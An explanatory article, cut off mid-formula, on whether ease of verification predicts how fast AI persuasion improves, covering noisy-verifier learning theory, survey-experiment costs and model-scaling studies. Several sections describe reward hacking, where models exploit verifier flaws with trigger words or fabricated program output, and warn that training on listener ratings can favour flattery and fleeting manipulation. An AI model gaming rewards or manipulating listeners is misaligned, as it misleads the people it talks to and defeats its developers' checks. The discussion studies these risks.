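# Persuasion as a partly verifiable skill: what ease of checking predicts about how fast AI persuasion improves

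## What verifiability means and how persuasion is measured

AI persuasion is the use of an AI system, today usually a chatbot built on a large language model, to change what people think or do. Researchers study it mostly with survey experiments, in which a person states an opinion, talks with the chatbot and states the opinion again. Verifiability is how quickly, cheaply and reliably someone can score an attempt at a task. According to a common forecasting rule, AI systems improve fastest at the tasks that are easiest to score. Computer programs and competition mathematics can be checked against tests and known answers, but nothing comparable exists for a ten-year business strategy. Persuasion is somewhere in between, because a survey can measure whether an opinion has moved, but the answer takes minutes to collect, costs money and varies for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. If the rule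 is right, it should predict how fast a partly verifiable skill like persuasion improves, and experiments can test that prediction.

### How a model learns from a reward

A large language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next word. Those probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training a model means changing its parameters.

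Developers train language models in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model predicts each next word in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the words that came next more probable. This stage is easy to score because the text contains the correct answers. A model can learn the style of a good political speech this way, but the score measures only how well it predicts the words, not whether the speech changed anyone's mind. "Model scale" here means the amount of computation used in pre-training.

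Post-training is whatever training follows, and it shapes how the model behaves. One method, supervised fine-tuning, has the model imitate selected examples. Another, reinforcement learning, lets the model make its own attempts. A verifier (a unit test, an answer key, a human judge) scores each attempt, and the algorithm makes the better-scoring attempts more probable. That score is the reward. In its simplest form one step looks like this:

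θ_new = θ + η · (R − b) · ∇ log p(y | x)

Here x is the task, y is the model's attempt, and p(y | x) is the probability that the model, with its current parameters θ, gives to that attempt. The last term is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the attempt more likely. R is the reward, b is the average reward for attempts at the same task, and η is a small step size. Suppose a model writes eight programs for one exercise and two of them pass the tests. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, b is 0.25, so each passing program gets a push of +0.75 and each failing one a push of −0.25. If R is partly luck, some pushes go the wrong way, and it takes a large number of attempts to average the luck out.

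In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, an automatic check determines the reward. At the end of 2025, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and a co-founder of OpenAI, described it as the new major stage of training (quoted in Willison, 2025). Models trained this way on mathematics and code puzzles began to break problems into intermediate steps without being shown how.

The verifier is the algorithm's only source of information about success, and *Veritas* (2026), a paper on generating verifiers automatically, describes two consequences. A task can't be used for training until someone writes a verifier for it, which is slow and expensive. And if the verifier has a flaw, training teaches the model to exploit it, a failure known as reward hacking. Verifiers for code are less reliable than their reputation suggests. When 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a well-known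 test of software engineering, they flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions, and the screening removed 68.3% of the tasks overall. So persuasion and code differ in degree, in how often their verifiers err and how serious the consequences are.

### The rule and its two versions

Checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. A sudoku takes a while to solve and a moment to check. The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, built a general rule on this gap. For some tasks the gap runs the other way: fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet in a minute that would take years to test. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify.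 He breaks verifiability into five conditions:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalability: many checks can run at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the check gives graded scores, so that one can rank many solutions to the same problem.

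These conditions matter because, when they hold, a training run can take many of the steps described above, and each step provides a lot of signal. Wei adds that people can make a task easier to verify. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and good test cases do the same for a program. People can even meet the fifth condition by averaging many pass-or-fail results into a graded score.

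"Law" is too strong a word for this rule. Verifiability has no agreed unit, so "proportional" can't be taken literally, and the rule is better at ranking tasks by how fast AI will improve on them than at predicting the rate of improvement. Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks proposed for AI are easy to verify and have so far been solved. But he also says that a benchmark failing the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence, because the record then contains few hard-to-verify tasks on which progress could have contradicted the rule.

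Karpathy's *Verifiability* (November 2025) argues that the best predictor of which jobs computers would take over in the 1980s was whether someone could specify the work as a fixed procedure. Now, he argues, it is whether someone can verify the result, because an AI can practise a verifiable task. He says the environment for this practice needs to be resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (an automated process scores each one). Where the environment has none of these properties, improvement has to come from imitation or from skills that happen to carry over from other training, which he regards as weaker routes.

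His examples are more interesting for persuasion than his conditions. He lists mathematics, code and, without comment, the time people spend watching videos among the verifiable tasks. He says creative and strategic work lags, as do tasks that combine real-world knowledge with context and common sense. Watching time is a human response with no correct value, so it meets Wei's first condition only if everyone agrees to treat more minutes as better. It counts as verifiable because video platforms log it automatically, for everyone, at almost no cost. A task can therefore depend entirely on what people do and still be easy to score. Attitudes aren't logged this way, so someone has to ask people about them.

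Forecasters already apply this rule to software. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt brought his forecasts forward most for large programming jobs that can be verified easily and with few resources. He expected that by the end of 2026, AI systems would succeed half the time at jobs of this kind that would take a person years or even decades. A later post, *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (2026), reports that the same models that do impressive engineering often produce poor work when asked to do original research from start to finish. According to the post, the standard explanation is that training on verifiable rewards favours tasks where good and bad outputs are easy to tell apart.

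### The standard persuasion experiment

Ruth, an invented listener, signs up on a website that pays people to take part in research. She rates her agreement, from 0 to 100, with three statements in favour of charging drivers to enter city centres, and her average is 35. She then chats for ten minutes with an AI model instructed to persuade her and rates the same statements again. Her average is now 48. How many of those 13 points did the AI cause?

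We can't tell from Ruth alone whether the conversation changed her rating, because we can't observe the rating she would have given without it. People give somewhat different answers to the same question fifteen minutes apart. Someone whose first answer was unusually low will tend to give a higher one the second time by chance. Thinking about the subject may also change Ruth's answer.

Researchers therefore recruit many people and randomly assign each to the persuasive conversation or a control group. Suppose both groups average 41 beforehand, and afterwards the persuaded group averages 52 and the control group 43. The persuasive effect is 52 − 43 = 9 points. The persuaded group rose by 11 points, but 2 of those would have come anyway, since the control group also rose by 2.

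*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used this design in the largest study of its kind at the time, with 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Conversations ran from two to ten turns and lasted nine minutes on average. *How do AI models persuade?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body whose staff took part in the study, defines persuasion the same way, as the difference in average opinion after the conversation, relative to people who had no persuasive conversation. Small choices in such a design affect the score. For the first set of conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues picked issues with moderate initial support, since someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can move up by only five points. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after random assignment, which could bias the result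 if the persuasion caused them to leave. The researchers checked for this by replacing each missing final answer with that person's first answer, and their main results held.

A group average measures the effect more precisely than Ruth's ratings do because random differences between people tend to cancel out. To use invented but plausible numbers, suppose final ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and correlate at 0.8 with first ratings. Adjusting for the first rating then reduces the standard deviation to 25 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 15 points, which is why experimenters ask for a rating beforehand even though the effect compares only the final ratings. With n people in each group, the standard error of the effect is 15 × √(2/n). That is 21 points for one persuaded person and one control, which is more than twice the effect itself. It falls to 2.1 points with 100 people in each group and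 about 0.7 with 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference between two chatbots' true effects at the usual 5% threshold, an experimenter needs about 3,500 listeners for each chatbot, whereas a unit test can usefully check a program in one run.

The measured effect also depends on what the control group does. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a study of how six models influence users' views, had a quarter of its participants chat with the bot about travel. Half of the study's twelve topics concerned chatbots and their dealings with people, so simply talking to one might have changed opinions. Comparison with an idle control group would have counted that change as part of the persuasive effect. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also used control conversations, about fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners. A neutral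 chat can't remove every other influence, however. If a participant raises her rating out of politeness to a chatbot that has just argued with her, the study counts that as persuasion, because the control group's chatbot didn't argue for a position on the topic being rated.

This measurement may not capture what people care about, because what someone says just after a conversation may differ from what they believe, and may not last. Researchers can narrow the gap with extra work. Hackenburg and colleagues went back to some listeners a month later, and the petition study recorded whether people signed a real petition as well as what they said about it. The score also doesn't depend on the method of persuasion, so an honest argument and a misleading one get the same score if they move Ruth equally far. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of persuasion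 by language models, points out that a system told to change someone's opinion will probably mix rational argument with manipulation, and that there may be no clear line between the two.

A coding benchmark can be scored from the model's output alone. Influence also depends on how susceptible the user is, how long the interaction lasts and where the system is used, according to *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. Automated tests can show that a model attempts to influence people, but they cannot measure the effect on them. The same model can therefore score differently with a different population or in a different setting.

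### The claim under test

If AI improves faster at tasks that are easier to check, persuasion should improve more slowly than code but faster than tasks with no usable check, such as long-range strategy. This is because a survey supplies a reward for persuasion, but the reward is noisy, slow and expensive to obtain.

Nobody appears to have published this forecast for persuasion itself, so it is best treated as an application of the general rule. Barnes (2021) made part of the argument in *Risks from AI persuasion*, writing that persuasion suits machine learning well because the task is short and feedback is easy to get in bulk. She calculated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour. But she also wrote that a person's stated opinion straight after the attempt is "not an ideal reward signal". She thought long-horizon strategic planning might take several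 years longer to arrive than capable persuasion, but she gave only a 15% chance that highly competent persuasion would become feasible at least a year before such planning. She gave a 30% chance for each of two milder forms, a companion bot and an assistant bot, and called the numbers "very made-up".

The other half, that AI will improve faster at mathematics and programming than at persuasion, appears in online discussion as a passing guess. People who make it tend to argue that evolution has already pushed human persuasion close to its limit, and they mention slow feedback only as an afterthought. This argument and the verification rule both predict that persuasion will lag behind code. But the verification rule also implies that progress in persuasion should speed up if feedback becomes easier to get, while better feedback would not move a limit set by evolution.

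## Theory: where persuasion falls between checkable and uncheckable tasks

### Three tasks on five conditions

The table below scores three tasks on the five conditions of Wei's verifier's law. The first is writing a program that has to pass unit tests. The second is persuasion, measured by the change in a listener's rating on a 0–100 scale. The third is giving advice whose worth shows only after years, such as which career to train for or which market a company should enter. The scores are rough judgements, because Wei gives no scale for the conditions.

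| Condition | Code with unit tests | Persuasion measured by attitude change | Advice whose worth shows after years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | High: developers agree that a program should pass its tests | Medium: anyone can read off the rating, but people disagree about whether it shows a changed belief | Low: people disagree about what makes a good career or a good company |
| Speed | High: tests run in seconds | Medium: a conversation with two ratings takes about a quarter of an hour | Low: the outcome takes years |
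| Scalability | High: thousands of programs can run at once on cheap machines | Medium: thousands of listeners can talk at once, but someone has to recruit and pay them | Low: few people will let an experimenter choose their career, and a company has only one history |
| Low noise | Medium: results repeat, but tests miss some bugs and reject some correct programs | Low: listeners differ from one another far more than two good replies differ in effect | Low: luck and later decisions swamp the effect of the advice |
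| Continuous reward | Medium: each test gives a pass or a fail, though the share of tests passed gives a grade | High: the rating is already a graded score | Medium: income and profit are graded, once they exist |

Persuasion scores at least as well as long-term advice in every row, so it ranks above advice whatever weight each condition gets. Code scores better than persuasion in the first four rows and worse in the fifth. The fifth matters least, since a developer can average many passes and failures into a grade, so code ranks first, persuasion second and advice third.

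Code scores only "medium" for noise because its tests can be flawed, as developers found with SWE-bench. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found many such errors in software. When researchers wrote 80 times as many tests for one well-known set of programming exercises, pass rates fell by as much as 19 to 29%. Even on SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of SWE-bench, for 28.5% of sampled tasks an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

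Persuasion and advice are both rated "low", but persuasion's rating depends on the budget, because testing on more listeners reduces the noise in the score. Advice to a company can't be tested this way, because nobody can rerun a decade of the company's history to average out luck.

### Learning from a verifier that makes mistakes

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how much a noisy verifier slows learning. They studied the kind of reinforcement learning described earlier. To keep the mathematics simple, they treat every attempt as either good or bad and let the verifier award only 1 or 0. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of good attempts that the verifier accepts. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad attempts that it accepts. Youden's index is the difference:

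J = TPR − FPR

Gupta and Joshi's review reports results for two checkers on the same competition mathematics problems. The rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J is 0.896 − 0, or about 0.90. The language model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its J is 0.838 − 0.336, or about 0.50. A coin toss has a J of 0, and a negative J means that the checker rewards bad attempts more often than good ones.

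J measures how much of the true signal gets through. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that if errors don't depend on what an attempt contains, its average reward is J times the reward it deserves, plus the false-positive rate. The false-positive rate is the same for every attempt, so it disappears when the training algorithm subtracts the group's average, leaving the correct signal multiplied by J.

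Rad and colleagues turn this into an equation for p, the share of the model's attempts that are bad:

dp/dt = −η · (J / σ(p)) · p²(1 − p)²

The left side is the change in p per training step, and η is the step size. The algorithm divides by σ(p), the standard deviation of the rewards, to keep its adjustments on a similar scale. The squares are there because the product p(1 − p) appears twice. It appears once because the algorithm learns by comparing attempts in a group, which requires both good and bad ones. It appears again because a probability close to 0 or 1 hardly moves when the parameters that determine it change.

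Suppose half of a model's attempts are bad. With a perfect verifier, J is 1 and σ is 0.5, so p falls by 0.125η per step. A verifier that accepts 75% of good attempts and 25% of bad ones has a J of 0.5. σ is still 0.5, so p falls by 0.0625η per step, and the model needs about twice as many steps to make the same progress.

Only J can change the sign of the right-hand side. If J is above 0, p shrinks towards 0, however slowly. If J is exactly 0, p stays where it is apart from random drift. If J is below 0, training makes the model worse until nearly every attempt is bad. So as long as J stays above 0, random error affects how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. This is encouraging for persuasion, because even a very noisy survey is more accurate than chance, which keeps J above 0.

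But this result assumes unlimited training and no limit on how far the model may move from its original behaviour. In practice, developers often add a penalty for moving too far. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and that a lower J leaves more bad attempts at that point. Gupta and Joshi similarly find in experiments that, with a fixed budget or such a penalty, random errors lower final accuracy as well as slowing learning.

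Rad and colleagues tested their equation by training a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems while deliberately corrupting the test results. Before training, the model solved about 13% of a separate set of problems at the first attempt. When the runs ended after 1,410 steps, it solved 20.8% with correct results, 18.6% with J at 0.7, 13.4% with J at 0, and 0.16% with J at −0.1. These runs support the claim about speed but do not test the claim about the end point.

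Listeners both reject good work and accept bad work, and at a J of 0.3 the kind of mistake also made a difference. The model solved 16.0% when the verifier's only mistake was to reject good programs, and 14.6% when its only mistake was to accept bad ones. The equation can account for this difference. Early on, when about 87% of attempts are bad, a verifier that accepts no bad programs gives few rewards, so σ is small (about 0.19, against 0.44 for the verifier that accepts some) and each reward has a bigger effect. Late in training the advantage reverses, and the model's last errors disappear faster with the verifier that never rejects good programs.

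Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that training on code tolerates considerable noise. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 374 short Python exercises and, for each group of attempts, reversed every test result with a set probability. With a reversal probability of up to 20% (J of 0.6), the average score late in training stayed within one percentage point of the 89.0% that the model reached with correct results. At 30% (J of 0.4) it was about two points lower, and at 40% (J of 0.2) it dropped substantially. The uncertainty is wide, though, with a 95% interval at 20% noise that runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

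Noise that affected attempts individually seemed to lower scores more than noise that affected whole groups. At a 10% error rate, the best score was 86.4% with individual noise and 89.1% with group noise, although the first figure comes from only two runs. Persuasion data resemble the individual case whenever several replies compete, because each reply has its own listeners, who make their own mistakes.

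### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

The equation treats a verifier's mistakes as random, or unrelated to what an attempt contains, so a model can't learn to cause them. Other mistakes are systematic and depend on some feature of the attempt, such as its format or a particular word. A systematic mistake is exploitable if the verifier rewards bad work because of a feature that the model can produce.

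In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted both kinds of error in a verifier for sums with decimals. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly affected the final result. They also made the verifier accept any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to start with it and still did the sums, mostly correctly. Soon almost every answer earned full marks, so the rewards no longer separated good answers from bad ones and learning stalled. When the word was "python", the model learned to write something that looked like a program and make up its output. Gupta and Joshi report final scores of 85.6% with a correct verifier, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

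Measuring the error rate before training wouldn't have given much warning. An error that is very rare at first can still ruin the result, because training makes whatever triggers it more common. Egashira and colleagues also made the verifier accept answers that were only close to correct. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and the model stopped improving.

Gupta and Joshi find the same pattern across the studies they reviewed. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that a model can learn to trigger make learning stall or collapse, sometimes even when the initial error rate is low. The evidence is strong but narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The review also left out most work on rewards learned from human preferences, which is the closest parallel to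 training on a survey.

Inattentive listeners add random error to persuasion data. Someone who watches television during the chat gives a final rating that has little to do with the chatbot's arguments. Random error also comes from slips in moving the rating slider and from chance differences between the people who see one reply and those who see another. The effect of these errors on the average rating shrinks as the number of listeners grows.

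Answers that listeners give to please are different, because the chatbot can encourage them. Suppose one reply makes a good case for charging drivers to enter city centres, and another makes a weaker case but flatters listeners so warmly that they feel rude disagreeing. If the second reply raises ratings more, training will favour flattery. Adding more listeners would only give a more precise estimate of the flattery's effect.

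A reward based on immediate ratings can also be exploited because agreement can be short-lived. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted listeners again a month after their conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 36 to 42% of the immediate effect remained. If every reply lost the same share of its effect, this fading would not harm training, since the best reply today would still be the best a month later. But if some tactics produce large shifts that fade and others produce smaller shifts that last, the reward favours the first kind.

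Both problems come from the choice of what to measure, so measuring more accurately doesn't solve them. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar problem in medicine, where a study trained a model to satisfy a written list of criteria. Even when a strong judge applied the criteria, judges that didn't use the list preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of questions.

### What a reliable comparison costs

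How many listeners does it take to tell which of two replies is more persuasive? The following example is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose the true effects of two replies differ by 2 points, and individual attitudes vary with an assumed standard deviation of 20 points. A developer shows each reply to n listeners, gives a reward of 1 to the reply with the higher average and gives the other 0. The better reply wins with probability

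P = Φ( 2 / (20 × √(2/n)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance in standard errors into a probability. The better reply gets its deserved reward with probability P, and the worse one gets an undeserved reward with probability 1 − P. J is therefore P − (1 − P), or 2P − 1.

The costs in the table use figures from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and they paid the ordinary people who acted as persuaders £12 an hour. If listeners are paid the same rate, a 14-minute conversation costs £2.80 in listener pay, before any fees or computation.

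| Listeners per reply | Chance that the better reply wins | J | Cost of one comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 0.06 | £5.60 |
| 100 | 76% | 0.52 | £560 |
| 400 | 92% | 0.84 | £2,240 |

With 100 listeners per reply, or 200 in all, the comparison is about as informative as the language-model judge that accepted a third of wrong mathematics answers. That judge costs almost nothing to run. Changing the assumed deviation would change the figures but not the overall conclusion. With a deviation of 15 points, the value used earlier for ratings adjusted for people's first answers, J for 100 listeners would be about 0.65. The size of the difference between the replies matters more. If they differed by only 1 point, the developer would need four times as many listeners to reach the same J.

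The total number of listeners matters more than how the developer divides them among comparisons. The developer could instead spend the £560 on 100 comparisons with one listener on each side. In the equation, 100 steps with a J of 0.056 add up to 5.6, against 0.52 for a single careful comparison. But 47 of the 100 comparisons would pick the wrong reply, so the developer would have to make each step much smaller to keep the model from drifting, which cancels the apparent advantage.

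Statistical correction can't replace listeners either. Cai and colleagues show that when the verifier's error rates are known, subtracting the false-positive rate from the reward and dividing by J recovers the correct reward on average. With one listener per reply, this turns a reward of 1 into about 9.4 and a reward of 0 into about −8.4. These values are so far apart that it takes a huge number of them for the average to be useful.

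A reward model reduces the number of listeners needed per reply by pooling many conversations. Most replies share features with others, such as citing a figure, telling a story or conceding a point, so a listener who hears one reply provides a little information about all the replies that resemble it. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on 56,283 conversations. Suppose that citing a figure adds 2 points and that the chatbot did so in half of these conversations. With the same assumed standard deviation of 20, the standard error on the effect of citing figures would be 20 × √(2/28,141), or about 0.17 points, so the effect would be easy to detect. The same conversations could be used to estimate the effects of many other features.

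At £12 an hour and nine minutes each, those conversations would cost about £100,000, which would pay for only about 180 separate comparisons at £560 each. Once trained, the reward model can score a new reply for the price of running it. Hackenburg and colleagues used it to choose the best of 12 or 20 candidate replies at every turn. Over an average conversation of seven turns, it scored at least 84 replies, without any of them having to be tested on new listeners first.

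Pooling mainly reduces random error. If flattery raised ratings in the original conversations, the reward model learns to score flattery highly. It can also add systematic errors of its own. A developer who relies on the reward model pays less for each score but runs a greater risk of training the AI to exploit errors in those scores.

### Five predictions

Together, verifier's law and the theory of noisy rewards lead to five predictions about persuasion.

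1. Larger models bring modest gains. A larger model may persuade better because it knows more and writes more clearly, which is transfer from other skills, but nothing in pre-training rewards changing someone's mind. Experiments on model size can show how many points a year this adds.

2. Training on listeners' responses brings larger gains. Here the reward finally depends on whether people change their ratings, and even poor data should have a J above 0. There is a limit, though. Rad and colleagues point out that this kind of training amplifies what a model already does at least occasionally. If a model never tries a tactic, the tactic can't earn a reward.

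3. The amount of response data limits the gains more than computation does. A developer whose code verifier is noisy can make up for it by training for longer, because another step costs only computing time. In persuasion, another step also needs more listeners. Rad and colleagues' model made eight attempts at each of 10,239 problems, twice over, which comes to about 164,000 scored attempts. Scoring that many persuasive conversations would cost about £460,000 with one listener each and about £46 million with 100. A large AI company could afford either, so what sets the pace is whether anyone chooses to pay.

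4. Progress comes in steps, when someone pays for data. A reward model is most reliable on replies like those it learned from. As training changes the persuader, its replies drift away from that batch and the scores become less trustworthy. Gupta and Joshi report a comparable decline in a verifier that worked without an answer key: it caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Gains from one batch of data should therefore level off until someone buys another. A long flat stretch could also mean that developers weren't trying.

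5. Immediate attitudes improve more than lasting beliefs. Training raises whatever the reward measures, and nearly all the affordable data consist of ratings given minutes after the conversation. Using belief a month later as the reward would mean paying people to come back and waiting a month for each round of scores. If developers train on immediate ratings alone, the share of the effect that lasts could even fall.

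None of these predictions includes a rate in points per year, because verifier's law gives only an ordering. Wei comes closest to a date when he says he believes that any solvable problem that meets all five conditions "will be solved in the next few years", but persuasion doesn't meet them all. Rad and colleagues' equation gives a rate per training step. With a J of 0.056, a model needs roughly 18 times as many steps as with a perfect verifier. The number of steps per year depends on how many listeners someone hires.

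### Two objections to the law

The law rests on the intuition that checking is easier than doing, which often fails. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will. *The Verification Horizon*, a paper on rewards for coding agents, argues that the intuition now fails in everyday software too, because agents can produce complicated solutions without much difficulty and checking them reliably has become the harder problem. Any test is also only a stand-in for what the person wanted.

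This objection limits the law but doesn't refute it, because the law predicts slow progress on tasks that are hard to check. Persuasion is one of those tasks. A model can write a reply in seconds, but testing whether that reply is 2 points better than another takes hundreds of people.

A customer who can't check a piece of software can reasonably refuse it and ask for a simpler version with clear code and thorough tests. People who trust checking sometimes suggest doing this for any kind of work, but it doesn't help with persuasion, because nobody can ask for an argument whose effect on strangers is obvious from reading it.

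The objection does change what the comparison with code means, because the high scores in the table belong to programs with good tests. A large software project whose users can't fully specify what they want is harder to verify, so its lead over persuasion should be smaller. A fair evaluation of the forecast should compare persuasion with code that tests can check well.

The other objection is the selection problem mentioned earlier. Popular benchmarks are easy to check, so the law might describe where people can see progress rather than where it happens.

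This objection can be answered for persuasion, because measuring a model's persuasiveness costs much less than training on it. By the earlier calculation, detecting a one-point difference between two chatbots takes about 3,500 listeners for each. At £2.80 a conversation, that comes to about £20,000, a small fraction of the cost of the training run described above. Researchers can therefore observe progress in persuasion even if developers don't train for it. If persuasion improved as fast as code without such training, that would be evidence against the law.

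The objection holds for long-term advice. If AI systems had become twice as good at ten-year business strategy over the past three years, no score could show it yet. Experiments can test whether persuasion improves more slowly than coding, but only theory supports the claim that persuasion improves faster than long-term advice.

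## Experiments that vary model size

Two large projects tested the first prediction, that larger models persuade only modestly better than smaller ones. One used single written messages and the other used conversations.

### Single messages

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared 24 models in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025). Twenty-two were open models, which anyone can download and modify, and ranged from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The other two were leading commercial models of early 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten American policy issues, such as abolishing the electoral college, for a total of 720 messages. In April and May 2024, 25,982 American adults gave their opinion on one issue each. Beforehand, some read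 a message by a model, others read one by a human, and a control group read nothing.

Models usually differ in post-training as well as size, so the researchers fine-tuned all 22 open models on the same 10,000 examples of instructions and good responses. The examples were not chosen to teach persuasion.

A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 points. The effect grew by 1.26 points (95% interval 0.65 to 1.87) for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the number of parameters, or about 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Returns therefore diminish, because going from 70 to 700 billion parameters brings the same gain as going from 7 to 70 billion but takes ten times as many additional parameters. Neither commercial model was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and no model was significantly more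 persuasive than the human messages.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues first released these results in 2024 under the title *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*. In the published version, they dropped the word "law" from the title and compared several curves. The best fit was S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of model size. It was nearly flat for tiny models, then steep, then nearly flat again. This curve implies that a model with 3 trillion parameters, ten times the size they assumed for the commercial models, would gain less than one point. A power law fitted only somewhat worse, and it implies that much larger models could gain as much as 5 points. The data favour the S-shaped curve, but not conclusively.

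Larger models may have persuaded better because their messages were more often legible, on topic and arguing for the right side. The researchers gave each message one point for each of these qualities, and models that averaged 2 or less out of 3 had no estimated effect on opinion. After the researchers adjusted for this score, the link between size and persuasion was no longer statistically significant. Length, readability, and moral or emotional language did not predict which models persuaded better. The commercial models already had perfect scores, so they could not improve on this measure. But the researchers did not randomly vary the scores, which may stand in for some other skill that grows with size.

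### Conversations

A model may have abilities that would show in a discussion but not in a 200-word message. Hackenburg and colleagues tested conversations in three studies, published in *Science* in December 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*.

| Study | Dates | Participants | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 2024 to January 2025 | 29,560 | 13 models of different sizes, without training for persuasion |
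| 2 | March to April 2025 | 27,605 | 5 models, with and without training for persuasion |
| 3 | April to May 2025 | 19,812 | 4 commercial models, with and without training for persuasion |

The studies' participant counts add up to the 76,977 in the paper's abstract, but some people took part in more than one study, so there were 42,357 unique participants. The first conversations in Study 1 covered ten issues, and all later conversations drew on another 697. The analysis of scale includes 17 of the project's 19 models.

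Participants rated three statements about their issue and explained their view in writing. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant a model and one of eight persuasion strategies, such as presenting facts, telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. They also randomised whether the model received information about the participant. Every model used the same mix of strategies, so the comparison of sizes doesn't depend on a prompt that happens to suit large models.

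This time the researchers measured scale by the amount of computation used in training. For the open models, their figures equal six arithmetic operations multiplied by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens (words or fragments of words). Qwen1.5-0.5B has 0.5 billion parameters and trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10²¹ operations. The researchers fine-tuned ten open models on the same 100,000 general conversations. They did no further training on the commercial models or on two open models that their developer had already post-trained.

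The table gives some of the results from Study 1.

| Model | Post-training | Computation (10²¹ operations) | Persuasive effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | Uniform | 7.2 | 1.2 (0.0 to 2.5) |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | Uniform | 26 | 1.7 (0.5 to 2.8) |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Uniform | 168 | 5.4 (4.5 to 6.4) |
| Qwen1.5-72B | Uniform | 1,296 | 6.3 (5.1 to 7.4) |
| Qwen1.5-72B-chat | Developer's own | 1,296 | 8.7 (7.6 to 9.8) |
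| Llama 3.1 70B | Uniform | 6,300 | 8.0 (6.8 to 9.1) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Uniform | 36,450 | 8.7 (8.1 to 9.3) |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Developer's own | about 38,100 | 8.4 (7.9 to 8.9) |

Over all 17 models and three studies, each tenfold increase in computation went with a gain of 1.59 points (interval 1.07 to 2.13). Among the ten models with uniform post-training the gain was 1.83 points (1.42 to 2.25). This is the better estimate of what scale does, because the models differ less in other ways. For Study 1 the fitted line is

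effect = 0.43 + 1.83 × log₁₀(C)

where C is computation in units of 10²¹ operations. It gives 2.0 points for the smallest model in the table and 8.8 for Llama 3.1 405B, against measured effects of 1.2 and 8.7.

A straight line may overstate how much the largest models gain from more computation. From Qwen1.5-0.5B to Qwen1.5-7B, 23 times the computation brought 4.2 points, or about 3.1 per tenfold increase. From Qwen1.5-7B to Llama 3.1 405B, 217 times the computation brought 3.3 points, or about 1.4 per tenfold increase. A curve predicted left-out results slightly better than the straight line, but the improvement was less than two standard errors, and the researchers kept the straight line. For forecasting, 1.83 is best treated as an average over models that were mostly far smaller than the leading ones.

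The two projects' results are closer than their slopes suggest. If a developer increases parameters and training text in the same proportion, ten times the computation allows only about 3.2 times the parameters. On the message study's logarithmic curve, that increase adds 1.26 × ln(3.2), or about 1.5 points, close to the 1.59 points for conversations. The match is rough, given the wide intervals and the differences in country, issues and format.

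### Why developers' own models can't isolate scale

For the seven models with their developers' own post-training, the slope was 0.32 points per tenfold increase, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. This result does not establish that scale has stopped mattering at the frontier.

The two versions of Qwen1.5-72B in the table have the same pre-training. The developer's version moved opinion by 2.4 points more than the version with uniform post-training, a larger difference than a tenfold increase in computation makes. Suppose that tenfold computation adds 1.6 points, but the smaller of two models has post-training worth 2.4 points more. The larger model will then score 0.8 points lower, and a line through the two will slope downwards even though scale helped. In general,

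estimated slope = true slope + Cov(log₁₀ C, u) / Var(log₁₀ C)

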